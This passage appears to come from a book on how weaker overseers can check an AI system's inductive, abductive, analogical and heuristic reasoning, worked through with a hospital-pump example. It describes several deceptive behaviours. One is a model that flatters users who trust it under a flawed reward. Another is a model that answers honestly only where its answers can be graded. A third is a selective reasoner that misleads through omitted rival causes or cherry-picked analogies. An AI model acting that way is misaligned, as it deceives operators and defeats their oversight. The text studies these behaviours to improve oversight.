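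Patterns of behaviour are harder to put into words. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph, 2026) describes an experiment in which a language model improved its performance by rewriting its own written instructions, while its weights stayed fixed. The reward was deliberately flawed. In one setting it favoured flattering users who trusted the model, and the resulting instructions explained in plain English how to recognise these users and what to tell them. An overseer could read and delete those instructions. But in two of the three settings, no set of instructions earned as much reward as ordinary training, which suggests that some of what a model learns in training is hard to write down.

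### From questions the overseer can grade to harder ones

Overseers also rely on induction about the AI system itself. They train or test it on questions they can grade, then trust it on questions they can't. (A later chapter covers track records of judgments given without reasons.) In easy-to-hard generalisation, a model trained on easy questions also does well on hard ones. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's answers, including the mistakes, does better than the supervisor.

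The best-known evidence for the second is a 2023 result described in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026). A model at the level of GPT-4, supervised only by one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between them. For example, if the supervisor scored 60 percent and the strong model could reach 90 with correct labels, a score of 75 would recover half of the gap. One possible reason is that the real pattern in the data is easier to learn than the supervisor's particular mistakes.

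The rest of the gap has been hard to close, and *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that models with weak supervisors still lag behind models trained on correct answers. The supervisor's confident mistakes are especially harmful when the new questions differ from the training questions. The paper proposes using a model's internal activity to estimate which of the supervisor's labels to trust.

Models seem to generalize less well when test questions differ more in difficulty from the training questions. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained models on some levels and tested them on others. Performance fell as the gap between training and test levels grew, whether the models were trained on the easier questions or the harder ones.

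*Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) is somewhat more encouraging. With almost every method it tested, training on easy problems also improved results on harder ones of the same form, such as five-step plans after training on three-step plans, though results got worse as complexity increased. But when the same procedures appeared in a different form, training barely helped or even made results worse, unless it was done in two specially designed stages. A change of form that looks trivial to a person may therefore matter more than an increase in difficulty.

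An overseer who can grade six levels of difficulty could train a model on the first three and measure how quickly its accuracy falls over the next three. The result would be reasonable evidence of the model's accuracy at level seven, but only weak evidence of its accuracy at level ten.

Ansh, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong, suggests instead taking the gradable questions from subjects that may be as hard as the ones we care about but easier to grade, because people have made more progress in them. Ansh's tentative example is the design of secure cryptographic protocols, as preparation for AI safety research. The model would then have to carry its skills and honesty over to a new subject, but not to a higher level of difficulty. This is plausible, but the results on changes of form are a reason to test it before relying on it.

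Goodman's problem applies here too. "Give the true answer" and "give the answer the overseer would accept" produce the same answer to every question the overseer grades correctly, so you can't tell from training on those questions which rule the model has learned. A model trying to deceive its overseer could also follow a third rule and answer honestly only when the overseer can grade the answer. Ansh warns that such a model could probably tell which subjects the overseer can grade. An operator might then verify that all the model's advice about small pumps is correct, but get a false answer about the large pump that supplies the hospital, where the operator can't verify the advice.

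## Inference to the best explanation

An operator who can't verify a prediction about the hospital's pump can ask for a diagnosis. Suppose the AI system answers that the shaft is misaligned, because misalignment best explains how the pump vibrates. This is abduction, also known as inference to the best explanation. The diagnosis contains three claims:

1. Misalignment is consistent with everything else the operator knows.
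2. Misalignment would account for the vibration.
3. No rival explanation does better.

The operator can often check the first two claims by deduction or calculation. If a laser reading from this morning showed a straight shaft, that would refute the first. The second would fail if misaligned shafts shake a pump at twice the shaft speed but this one shakes at five times. The third claim is about every explanation the system left out, so the diagnosis itself gives the operator very little to check.

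### Explanations in formal logic

Eiter and Gottlob (1995), in *The Complexity of Logic-Based Abduction*, worked out how hard such problems are in propositional logic, where every statement is simply true or false. A problem consists of a theory T, a list H of possible hypotheses and a set M of observations. An explanation is a set S of hypotheses from H such that:

- T and S can all be true together, and
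- T and S together entail M.

Suppose T contains the rules "a misaligned shaft makes the pump vibrate" and "loose bolts make the pump vibrate", and we observe that the pump vibrates. Misalignment is one explanation, loose bolts are another, and the two together are a third. The laser reading rules out misalignment, so adding it to T leaves only loose bolts as an explanation.

For the first condition, the AI system can give a short certificate by listing which statements are true in one possible scenario. The overseer can then check that the scenario satisfies T and S. The second condition is harder to confirm because the observations must hold in every scenario that satisfies T and S, and 100 statements allow about 10³⁰ scenarios. The system can offer a formal proof for a kernel to check, but no known method always produces a short one. Checking a given explanation is complete for the class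 Dᵖ, which means it is as hard as answering one question of each type.

Deciding whether any explanation exists is harder still. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which roughly means that a program would face a huge search through the possible sets S even if it could check each set instantly. The third claim, that no better explanation exists, is about as hard to confirm. If "better" means "uses fewer hypotheses", confirming it is complete for the complementary class, Π₂ᵖ.

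A weak judge could still settle the third claim if both debaters were perfect. Bob names a smaller set of hypotheses and gives a scenario showing that the set is consistent with T. Alice replies with a scenario in which T and Bob's hypotheses are true but the pump doesn't vibrate. The judge only has to check the two scenarios.

Some restricted cases are easier. Each rule in a Horn theory either derives one fact from others or forbids a set of facts from all being true. With such rules, a program can check a given explanation quickly, though deciding whether one exists is still NP-complete. If no rule forbids any combination of facts, finding an explanation is also easy, because the program can assume all the hypotheses together and see whether the observations follow. But even then, confirming that no smaller explanation exists is coNP-complete.

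All these results take the list H as given. If H leaves out the true cause, a program can search every combination of hypotheses and never find it.

### A rival left off the list

Bayes' rule shows how much omitting a possible cause can matter. The prior is how probable a cause was before anyone noticed the vibration, and the likelihood is how probable the vibration would be if that were the cause. Each cause's weight is its prior multiplied by its likelihood. If we assume that only one cause is at work, the probability of each cause is its share of the total weight. Cavitation is the formation of vapour bubbles at the intake.

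| Cause | Prior | Likelihood | Weight | Probability if only the first two are possible | Probability with cavitation added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 69% | 38% |
| Worn bearing | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 31% | 17% |
| Cavitation | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | – | 45% |

If the system mentions only misalignment and a worn bearing, the operator will be 69 percent confident in misalignment. Adding cavitation lowers that to 38 percent and makes cavitation the best explanation. The omission misleads the operator even though every prior and likelihood the system gives is correct.

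Misalignment is 2.25 times as probable as a worn bearing whether or not the list of possible causes includes cavitation. So the operator can accept that misalignment is more probable than a worn bearing without accepting that it is probably the cause.

An operator who sees the priors can also notice that they add up to only 0.3. If the other 0.7 belonged to causes that always produce this vibration, the probability of misalignment would be 0.18/0.96, or 19 percent. The two stated priors and likelihoods therefore show only that this probability is between 19 and 69 percent. A selective reasoner can hide this by reporting only "69 percent misalignment, 31 percent bearing".

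People are bad at noticing such gaps. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied diagrams that sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. In one experiment, mechanics estimated how often each branch explains why a car won't start. Some of them saw a diagram with three major branches missing. Their estimates for "all other problems" should have risen to cover the missing branches, but rose only about half as much as needed. People also gave a branch more importance when the diagram split it in two. A system could therefore make misalignment look more probable by listing "angular misalignment" and "parallel misalignment" separately.

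### The best of a bad lot

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen turned this problem into a general objection in 1989. The best available explanation may be the best of a bad lot, because the true one may not have occurred to anybody. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) explain in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that we can choose only among explanations we have come up with, so we need a further premise to conclude that the best of them is true.

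In the pump example, the premise that the two-item list contains the true cause can be given a probability. Multiplying that probability by 69 percent gives the probability of misalignment, so misalignment is more likely than not only if the premise has a probability of more than about 72 percent.

In *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, Dellsén divides the replies into "reactionary" ones, which reject the objection, and "revisionary" ones, which change the rule of inference. He answers three reactionary replies. Peter Lipton suggested comparing a hypothesis with its negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén replies that a negation such as "the shaft is not misaligned" doesn't explain the vibration, so any hypothesis that explained anything would rank above it. Lipton also proposed an indirect comparison, in which plain misalignment ranks above the negation if a more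 specific hypothesis does, such as "the shaft has been misaligned since Tuesday". But this still requires a comparison with the negation. Bayes' rule has the same difficulty, because the likelihood of vibration without misalignment is an average over all the other causes, including the ones nobody listed.

Lipton's second argument was that people who can reliably rank explanations must already know enough to have thought of the true one. Even if this is right about scientists, it should not reassure the overseer of a selective reasoner, because a system that ranks causes well can also identify which one to omit.

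Jonah Schupbach argued that the objection is like faulting deduction for false premises, since the problem lies in the candidate explanations and not in the inference. He may be right, but the operator still needs to know whether the candidates are good. The premises of a deduction are at least stated, while a diagnosis often depends on an unstated premise that its list of candidates is complete.

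Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, agrees that Lipton's replies fail, but holds that justification for believing an explanation doesn't depend on comparing it with rivals. The pump seems to be a counterexample, because misalignment accounts for the vibration equally well whether or not we consider cavitation, yet its probability falls by 31 percentage points when we do.

The revisionary replies are more useful to an overseer. In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) allows the inference only after the reasoner has justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. An operator could find those explanations in the pump maker's troubleshooting table, and could then easily catch a system that skipped cavitation. Dellsén favours a return to Peirce's abduction, which yields only a suspicion worth testing.

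### How well models choose and produce explanations

An overseer who wants a fuller list of explanations might ask a model for one, but models seem to be much better at judging explanations than at producing them.

In *Wiring the 'Why'*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on both producing explanations and choosing among supplied ones. The clearest comparison used DDXPlus, a set of medical cases. When GPT-5.4 ranked diagnoses from a supplied list, its top three included the right one 98.7 percent of the time. When it had to produce three diagnoses itself, they included the right one 63 percent of the time.

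*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani et al., 2026) tested eight newer models on 27 datasets, with 50 cases from each. In one dataset, ART, the task is to explain what happened between two events, such as a woman leaving for work and later finding her kitchen floor wet. The models averaged 84.5 percent when choosing between two explanations and 38.2 percent when writing their own. On e-CARE, a set of questions about causes, the scores were 82.8 and 47.5 percent.

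These two gaps are probably overstated, because guessing between two options is right 50 percent of the time, and a second model graded the written explanations against a single reference answer, which can be harsh. In *GEAR* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025), nine models produced 50,340 hypotheses for 1,500 puzzles about hidden rules. The usual scoring against one reference answer would have marked around 80 percent of the equally plausible hypotheses wrong.

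Judging also gets harder when the evidence is long. GPT-5.4 picked the right answer 42.9 percent of the time on True Detective, a set of detective stories that people solve 47 percent of the time on average. The best score in *AbductionBench* a few months later was 73 percent.

A good judge should also be able to reject all the explanations it is given. Abe, Ando and colleagues (*Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*, 2026) gave models a rule, an observation and three options, one of which was "Neither is a good explanation". Without worked examples, GPT-4 never chose that option in the 108 cases where it was correct. After seeing eight examples, Llama-3-70B got 63 percent of those cases right. This is weak evidence about current systems, because both models are now old and the cases were logical exercises that didn't require noticing a missing cause.

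Diagnosis usually means gathering evidence over time, and models did worse at that. In one *AbductionBench* task, they had to name the group behind a cyberattack as 15 to 25 pieces of evidence arrived over four to six turns. In 78.5 percent of the 400 runs, the model named the same group at every turn. Models went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only 7 runs, and from right to wrong in 2. In another task, models chose which tools to use to diagnose failures in cloud services. The best model found both the faulty component and the type of fault in 10 percent of cases, and four models never found both.

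The researchers turned off or minimized the models' extended reasoning for these tasks and ran each case only once. The strongest systems would presumably do better. Still, an operator who learns something new about a pump should perhaps give all the evidence to a fresh copy of the system, which has no earlier diagnosis to repeat.

### Asking for more rivals

Several AI systems might each propose causes that the others miss. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests how completely models can list rival explanations, on problems where a program can list every valid answer. In one type of problem, the model learns which parts of a system change when someone disturbs each part, and proposes diagrams of what affects what. Suppose disturbing A changes B and C, disturbing B changes C, and disturbing C changes nothing else. Then A must affect B, and B must affect C, but A may or may not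 also affect C directly, so two diagrams fit the observations.

On a larger problem with 160 valid diagrams, GPT-5 made 160 proposals. All were valid, but many were repeats, so they covered only 71 percent of the valid diagrams. If each valid diagram were equally likely to be the true one, the true diagram would be missing from GPT-5's list 29 percent of the time. An overseer who checked whether each proposal was valid would find no errors, even if the true diagram were missing.

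Different models can also miss the same explanations. In a second type of problem, the models proposed logical formulas for how two parents' traits determine a child's. At first, none of the seven models found any of the valid formulas in the more complex group, so pooling their lists would not have recovered any. Tripling the number of proposals didn't reliably help the three models tested this way. But a formula with two yes-or-no inputs can behave in only 16 ways, so many of the missing formulas must have made the same predictions as simpler ones. Missing these duplicates would matter less to an operator than missing cavitation.

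Four of the seven models found some complex formulas when the prompt asked for a specific level of complexity. Grok-4 went from 0 to 17 percent. GPT-5 also found a few, but its total coverage fell from 38.5 to 30.8 percent because it made fewer attempts at simple formulas. The equivalent for a pump would be to ask separately for mechanical, hydraulic and electrical causes. This seems better than repeatedly asking "What else could it be?", though nobody appears to have tested it on pumps.

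The operator could also reward an opponent for finding a rival explanation, based on how far it lowers the probability of misalignment. Cavitation would earn 31 points. A far-fetched cause with a prior of 0.001 would earn about 0.3 points even if it made the vibration certain. The operator has to check the opponent's priors and likelihoods, but doesn't have to think of the rival explanation.

A failed search by the opponent is more reassuring if the opponent is good at finding missing causes. Suppose the true cause has a 50 percent chance of being missing from the list, and the opponent would find a missing cause 80 percent of the time. If the opponent finds nothing, the chance that the true cause is missing falls to 17 percent. If a second, equally able and fully independent opponent also found nothing, it would fall to 4 percent.

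### A test that separates the candidates

He et al. call two hypotheses separable if some new input makes them predict different results. One of their examples is a hidden rule that turns 1, 10 and 100 into 1. The rule might reverse the digits or divide the number by itself. Testing 25 would separate these hypotheses, because reversing the digits gives 52 and dividing the number by itself gives 1.

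Raising the pressure at the pump's intake should stop vibration caused by cavitation but not vibration caused by a misaligned shaft. Suppose the vibration has a 95 percent chance of continuing if the cause is misalignment or a worn bearing, and a 10 percent chance if the cause is cavitation. If it continues, the probability of misalignment rises from 38 to 64 percent.

Some experiments rule out far more rival hypotheses than others. *HypoSpace* includes real data on six yeast genes, and more than 100 hypotheses can fit the early results. Disabling one pair of genes, which kills the cell, ruled out many more hypotheses than disabling other pairs did.

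The intake test only helps an operator who has thought of cavitation. A better test would give a result that is unlikely under every other explanation, listed or not. Suppose a gauge on the coupling shows a large offset 95 percent of the time when misalignment is the cause, and at most 5 percent of the time otherwise. Before reading the gauge, an operator who has heard only of misalignment and worn bearings puts the probability of misalignment between 19 and 69 percent. A large offset raises the lower bound to 81 percent, even if all the unlisted causes always produce this vibration.

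This one measurement is more useful than any of the searches for rival explanations, and the operator can interpret it without a complete list of rivals. But it can't be made if the mechanics have already scrapped the pump. To work out what destroyed the pump, the operator may then have only the old vibration data and whatever causes people and AI systems can think of.

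## Reasoning by analogy

When nobody can measure a pump directly, a similar pump may still provide some evidence about it. For example, the AI system might warn that the casing of the hospital's pump may crack, on the grounds that a pump of the same model cracked at another plant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of such arguments. A source (here, the other plant's pump) and a target (the hospital's pump) share some features, and the source has a further feature, so the target probably has it too.

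| | Source: the other plant's pump | Target: the hospital's pump |
|---|---|---|
| Model | K40 | K40 |
| Operating pressure | 6 bar | 6 bar |
| Casing | Cracked | Will crack? |

The philosopher Mary Hesse set out analogies in two columns like these. Similarities run across the rows, while causal links run down the columns. The operator can check the rows by reading two rating plates and two pressure gauges. Checking the columns is usually much harder, because the operator has to find out whether the model and the pressure helped cause the crack.

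### Why likeness is not enough

John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance makes the conclusion a little more probable, unless we know the resemblance is irrelevant. An example in Davies and Russell's *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy* shows why counting resemblances doesn't work. Someone examines a red robin whose legs are longer than its beak and whose beak is scratched. They can reasonably expect the next red robin to have legs longer than its beak, but not to have a scratched beak, even though the two birds are equally alike in both cases.

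Dedre Gentner's *Structure-Mapping* (1983) proposes that analogies depend more on shared relations than on surface features. Water in a pipe looks nothing like electricity in a wire, but raising the pressure difference increases the flow, just as raising the voltage increases the current. Gentner also proposes that an analogy is better when the relations it matches form a connected system.

An overseer can check that an analogy pairs each item in one case with the same item in the other throughout. If the AI system compares one pump's outlet pressure with the other's inlet pressure, the match is worthless.

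A consistent and detailed mapping can still mislead. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, so perhaps they could live on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life less likely, so the argument is stronger for ancient Mars. Similarly, if the cracked pump had a reinforced casing, a pump without one would resemble it less but be more likely to crack.

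### A link that can carry over

Hesse therefore required that the shared features be causally linked, in the source, to the feature being inferred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this too strict. In 1749, Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the "electrical fluid" in his laboratory. The fluid was attracted to pointed metal, so he suggested that lightning would be too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the attraction to points, but the analogy still justified an experiment.

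In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) requires an argument by analogy to state a link in the source that could also hold in the target. The link can be a cause, a correlation or a mathematical proof, and there must be no known difference between the two that would break it.

One of his examples starts from the fact that, among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. By analogy, the cube should have the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. To judge this analogy, we need to know why the square has the largest area. If the sides are a and b, the perimeter fixes a + b, and the product of two positive numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. The same is true of three numbers. A box with sides a, b and c has faces of area ab, bc and ca. The surface area fixes their sum, and their product is (abc)², the square of the volume. So the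 volume is largest when the three areas are equal, which makes the box a cube. The reasoning for rectangles also works for boxes, so the analogy leads to a proof.

The operator should ask for the failure report on the other plant's pump. If the listed cause is long operation at 6 bar, the operator has a reason to worry. If the listed cause is that someone dropped the pump during installation, the analogy fails, even though every similarity in the table is real.

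Weaker overseers may be especially bad at judging which similarities matter in an analogy. According to The SAGE Encyclopedia of Lifespan Human Development (2018), novice students sort physics problems by the objects in them, such as blocks on a slope, while expert physicists sort them by the principle needed to solve them. An overseer who judges like a novice could find a superficial analogy more convincing than a sound one.

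### Stating the missing premise

Davies and Russell show how to turn an analogy into a deduction. Consider two 1982 Ford Mustangs with the same specification and in the same condition. If one is worth $3,500, the other probably is too, but if one is red, the other could be any colour. The difference is that we already know that a car's make, model, year, condition and so on determine its value, and that they don't determine its colour. Davies and Russell call this kind of knowledge a determination rule. In its simplest form, it is:

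for all x and y, if F(x) = F(y), then G(x) = G(y)

Here F stands for the determining features and G for the feature we want to know. The rule doesn't give the value of any particular car, so we still need the source. For the pump, the full argument is:

1. A pump's model and operating pressure together determine whether its casing cracks.
2. Both pumps are K40s operating at 6 bar.
3. The other pump's casing cracked.
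4. So the hospital's pump will crack.

This is a valid deduction, and the question of relevance is now an explicit premise that the operator can dispute.

A determination rule makes overall likeness irrelevant. In one of Davies and Russell's examples, a program must infer what language Jack speaks. Jack is British, male and six feet tall. Giuseppe is also male and six feet tall, but he is Italian and speaks Italian. Jill is British, female and two inches shorter, and she speaks English. The program is given the rule that nationality determines native language (with exceptions such as Switzerland), so it uses Jill as the source and ignores Giuseppe, although he has more in common with Jack.

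Adding irrelevant features to a rule does not weaken its logic, so a cautious operator could require the two pumps to match in age, water quality and method of installation as well. This makes the rule more likely to be true but leaves fewer past pumps to compare with, and perhaps none.

The rule itself usually needs inductive support. One uncracked K40 that has run at 6 bar for as long as the cracked pump did is enough to refute it. Confirming it is harder, because pumps can have matching outcomes even if the rule is false. Suppose 5 percent of all pumps crack, whatever their model or pressure. Two pumps with the same model and pressure will then have the same outcome 90.5 percent of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), mostly because neither cracks. There is about a 14 percent chance that 20 such pairs would all match.

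Pumps that match one that cracked are more informative. If the rule is true, they should all crack too, but if model and pressure make no difference, only 5 percent should. Rules like this rarely hold without exception, and *Determination, uniformity, and relevance* (1988) defines a statistical counterpart for such cases. If 8 out of 10 matching pumps cracked, the operator can use that frequency. The argument is then an ordinary induction, and the pump the AI system first cited is just one more case.

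Often nobody knows all the relevant features. Easwaran, in a review of *By Parallel Reasoning*, notes that people typically use analogies in fields they don't yet understand well enough for stronger arguments. In 1934, the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures, so he guessed that meperidine might share morphine's narcotic effects. He had no determination rule, but the analogy was a good reason to test the guess, and tests on animals and then people showed that meperidine was an effective painkiller. An operator can likewise check the warning about the casing by having someone inspect the casing for cracks.

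### Choosing a convenient source

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that "the presentation of an analogical argument is always partisan", because advocates stress similarities and critics stress differences. A selective reasoner can also choose which case to draw the analogy from.

Suppose other plants have 400 K40s running at 6 bar, and 8 of them have cracked. The AI system describes each pump by 20 further yes-or-no features, such as whether it stands outdoors. If these features are unrelated to cracking and each has an even chance of matching the hospital's pump, a given cracked pump has a 13 percent chance of matching on at least 13 of them. There is a 68 percent chance that at least one of the eight does. The system can cite that pump, list the 13 similarities and leave out the 7 differences. Everything it reports is true, but it leaves out that 98 percent of the 400 pumps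 have not cracked. The operator can't discover this by checking what the system did report, as with a diagnosis that omits a rival explanation.

An opponent can help by offering counter-analogies. Suppose it cites a K40 that has run at 6 bar for just as long without cracking. This refutes the rule that pump model and pressure determine the outcome, so the system has to add another condition. It might reply that the cracked pump and the hospital's pump both handle sandy water, while the opponent's pump handles clean water. The operator can check whether the water is sandy in each case and ask why sand would crack a casing.

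The system will probably find a reply of this kind, because the opponent's pump lacks about half of the 13 features that the cracked pump shares with the hospital's. That gives the system six or seven possible replies. Each new counter-analogy removes about half of those that remain, so after five counter-analogies in total, fewer than one remains on average (13/2⁵ = 0.4). The system could still combine several features into a more complicated rule, but it would need evidence for that rule, and few past pumps would fit it.

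The operator can't learn from counter-analogies how common cracking is. If each side may cite five pumps, the operator sees five that cracked and five that didn't, whether the true rate is 2 percent or 50 percent. The opponent would do better to report the full count, 8 cracked pumps out of 400. Sometimes it can't, because plants seldom write reports about pumps that don't crack.

### Analogies in court

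Courts have long dealt with opposing sides that choose their own analogies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precedent and Analogy in Legal Reasoning* points out that any two cases share some description, so whether they are alike depends on the legal issue. Knives are like guns if the issue is weapons, and like teaspoons if the issue is cutlery.

In a 1932 case, a woman fell ill after drinking ginger beer from an opaque bottle that contained a decomposing snail. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held the manufacturer liable. The ruling could be read as covering only drinks, anything people consume, or any article that can injure someone if its maker is careless. A later court extended it to engineers whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But another court refused to apply it to a workman injured by a defective crane. The House of Lords had ruled as it did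 partly because the consumer couldn't examine the product before using it, whereas the workman could examine the crane and knew about its defects.

Lawyers call this last move distinguishing. To distinguish an earlier case, a court must keep every factor in the earlier ruling and add at least one more, and the narrower ruling must still support the earlier result. An overseer could impose similar conditions on the AI system when it replies to a counter-analogy. Courts also publish their reasons, so a later judge can see which features of the earlier case mattered, while an operator who has only a record that a pump cracked can't tell which features of that case mattered.

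Strict precedent also limits the choice of sources. *Why Precedent in Law (and Elsewhere) is Not Totally (or Even Substantially) About Analogy* explains that lawyers choose analogies from many candidates to help reach the best decision, but that a precedent binds even a judge who disagrees with it. This constraint is justified largely because it makes the law more predictable. However, a court's decision partly determines what the law is, whereas a decision about one pump doesn't affect whether another will crack. The legal example is therefore good evidence that opponents can expose weak analogies, but it doesn't show how often the surviving ones lead to true predictions.

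### Analogies made by language models

In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy problem. In one kind, "a b c d" changes to "a b c e", and the solver has to change "i j k l" in the same way. Most people answer "i j k m". When critics later shuffled the alphabet, the models did much worse, which suggested that they had relied on the problems' similarity to their training data.

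Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the models were bad at counting positions in a list, not at analogy. When GPT-4 could write and run code to find each letter's position, it did about as well as people.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested other kinds of problem, including a square of numbers with one entry missing, normally at the bottom right. When they moved the gap elsewhere, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81 to 48 percent, while people's accuracy didn't fall. This drop is harder to attribute to difficulty with counting, especially as GPT-4 could correctly say where the gap was.

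When GPT-4 had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third, it was right 16 times out of 18 when the right answer came first and 11 out of 18 when it came second. An overseer who uses a model to compare analogies should therefore try both orders. These models are now old, and the dispute is mostly of historical interest.

Later work looked at why models get such problems right. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, used 480 puzzles in which the solver sees a few coloured grids change and has to change a new grid in the same way. They also asked for the rule in words. OpenAI's o3 got 76 percent of the grids right when it received them as text, compared with 73 percent for people, who saw pictures. But about 27 percent of o3's correct answers came with a wrong rule or one that the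 designers hadn't intended, compared with about 7 percent for people. (The team couldn't classify roughly 19 percent of the human rules.)

In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro instead sorted the shapes by size, then by the arbitrary number representing each colour, and removed the first two. This rule fitted every example but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. Someone who read the rule could have seen the problem before applying the rule to that grid.

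*ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) tests more distant analogies. Its 200 puzzles represent real objects and processes as coloured grids. In one, ice turns into cold water only where it touches hot water, and the total number of coloured squares stays the same. Undergraduates got 69 percent right in a single attempt, allowing for minor slips. GPT 5.2, the best of the four models tested, solved 51 percent when given up to 12 attempts at each, though stronger models have come out since.

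The undergraduates also described the analogy they had in mind. Those who described a valid one were more likely to get the grid right, but the correlation was only 0.39. So a valid analogy is some evidence that the answer is right, but the reasoner can still make mistakes when applying it.

None of these studies measured how well a weaker overseer can check an analogy from a stronger reasoner. The closest is a test in the study by Beger and colleagues, in which four graders independently classified 192 rules and pairs agreed about 85 percent of the time on average. But the graders were judging simple puzzles and could compare each rule with the one the designers intended. The operator of the hospital's pump would have no intended answer to compare with.

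## Heuristic rules and estimates

The word "heuristic" can mean a rule of thumb that guides a search, such as trying the busiest pump first when planning a schedule. It can also mean a rough argument for an unproven estimate, such as the estimate that no more than about 565 taps will be open at the town's peak. An overseer can often ignore a rule of thumb and check what the search found. A rough argument is harder to check, because one omitted fact can change the estimate completely.

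### Searches that leave a certificate

Suppose a utility wants to know which of two pumps, A and B, to run tonight, and has three rules:

1. At least one of the pumps runs.
2. If B runs, A runs.
3. If A runs, B runs.

Running both pumps obeys all three rules, which anyone can confirm by checking each one in turn. Computer scientists call such a solution a satisfying assignment, and it is a certificate that the rules are compatible. With thousands of pumps and valves, a program might need very good heuristics to find a solution overnight, but the overseer would check it the same way.

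Now add a fourth rule, that A and B never run together. No combination works any more, so the program has no solution to show. Many programs of this kind can write a log instead, in which every line follows from the rules and the lines before it. Here the log needs only two lines:

- A runs. (If it didn't, rule 1 would make B run, and rule 2 would then make A run.)
- Contradiction. (A runs, so rule 3 makes B run, and rule 4 forbids that.)

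A short, separate program can check each line of the log by following the rules, without guessing. The overseer has to trust only this checker, as with a proof assistant's kernel. The main drawback is that logs can be very long. The log for one problem about Pythagorean triples, solved in 2016, took up about 200 terabytes, and nobody knows how to keep logs short for every problem. Someone also has to confirm that the rules describe the real pumps.

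### "The best plan I found"

Many searches return the best answer found, which may not be the best possible. Suppose an AI system offers a pumping schedule that costs £410 a day as the best it found. The operator can confirm the £410 by adding up the costs. But the search produces no certificate that a much cheaper schedule doesn't exist, and the system's description would be true even if it had tried only three schedules. The quality of the rule of thumb used to guide the search therefore matters, because a poor one could easily miss a £300 schedule.

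A separate argument can sometimes establish a limit on how much better another plan could be. If the pumps must use at least 4,000 kilowatt-hours a day, and electricity never costs less than 10p per kilowatt-hour, no schedule can cost less than £400. The operator then knows that the £410 schedule is within £10 of the cheapest, however the system found it.

If the best limit anyone can prove is £200, the operator learns much less. They could reward a second system for finding a cheaper schedule, but if it found none, that would be weak evidence that none exists, unless the system searches well.

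### Independent until shown otherwise

The tap estimate treated households as independent. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) describes the general method. If we know how likely two events are but nothing about how they are related, we multiply their probabilities to estimate the probability that both happen. If we later notice something that connects them, such as a televised cup final, we correct the estimate.

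Their main example is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Suppose we want to estimate how many pairs there are below one million without listing them. Around a number x, about 1 in ln x numbers is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near one million that is about 1 in 14. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about 1 in (ln x)² numbers. Adding up 1/(ln x)² for every x from 2 to a million gives about 6,250 pairs. (Christiano and colleagues use the simpler formula N/(ln N)², which gives about 5,240 because it ignores the fact that primes are more common among smaller numbers.)

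But the two events are connected. Half of all numbers are odd, and x + 2 is odd whenever x is, so both are odd half the time. If they were independent, both would be odd only a quarter of the time, so we should double the estimate.

Divisibility by 3 lowers the estimate instead. If the two numbers were independent, neither would be a multiple of 3 in 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 of cases. But this happens only when x leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, which is 1/3 of cases. So we multiply the estimate by (1/3)/(4/9) = 0.75. For any odd prime p, the same reasoning gives a factor of (1 − 2/p)/(1 − 1/p)², which gets closer to 1 as p grows.

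| Correction added | Factor | Estimated pairs below one million |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 6,250 |
| Divisibility by 2 | 2 | 12,500 |
| Divisibility by 3 | 0.75 | 9,370 |
| Divisibility by 5 | 0.94 | 8,790 |
| Divisibility by all larger primes | 0.94 | 8,250 |

The true count is 8,169, so the final estimate is only 1 percent too high.

This estimate takes a page of arithmetic, while proofs about twin primes are extremely hard to find. Mathematicians believe there are infinitely many twin primes, but the best result that 凤凰网's *张益唐孪生素数猜想，被GPT-6破新纪录！* (2026) reported in September was that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 186 apart. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs are less than 70 million apart, and other mathematicians lowered this to 246 and then, in August 2026, to 240. AI systems from Axiom and OpenAI lowered it to 212 and 186 on a single day in September.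 As Christiano and colleagues explain, an estimate has to account only for the connections that someone has noticed, but a proof has to rule out every other connection that could change the answer.

### Why estimates can be overturned

For the same reason, estimates can be badly wrong. The starting argument above also predicts about 6,250 pairs of consecutive numbers that are both prime, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even.

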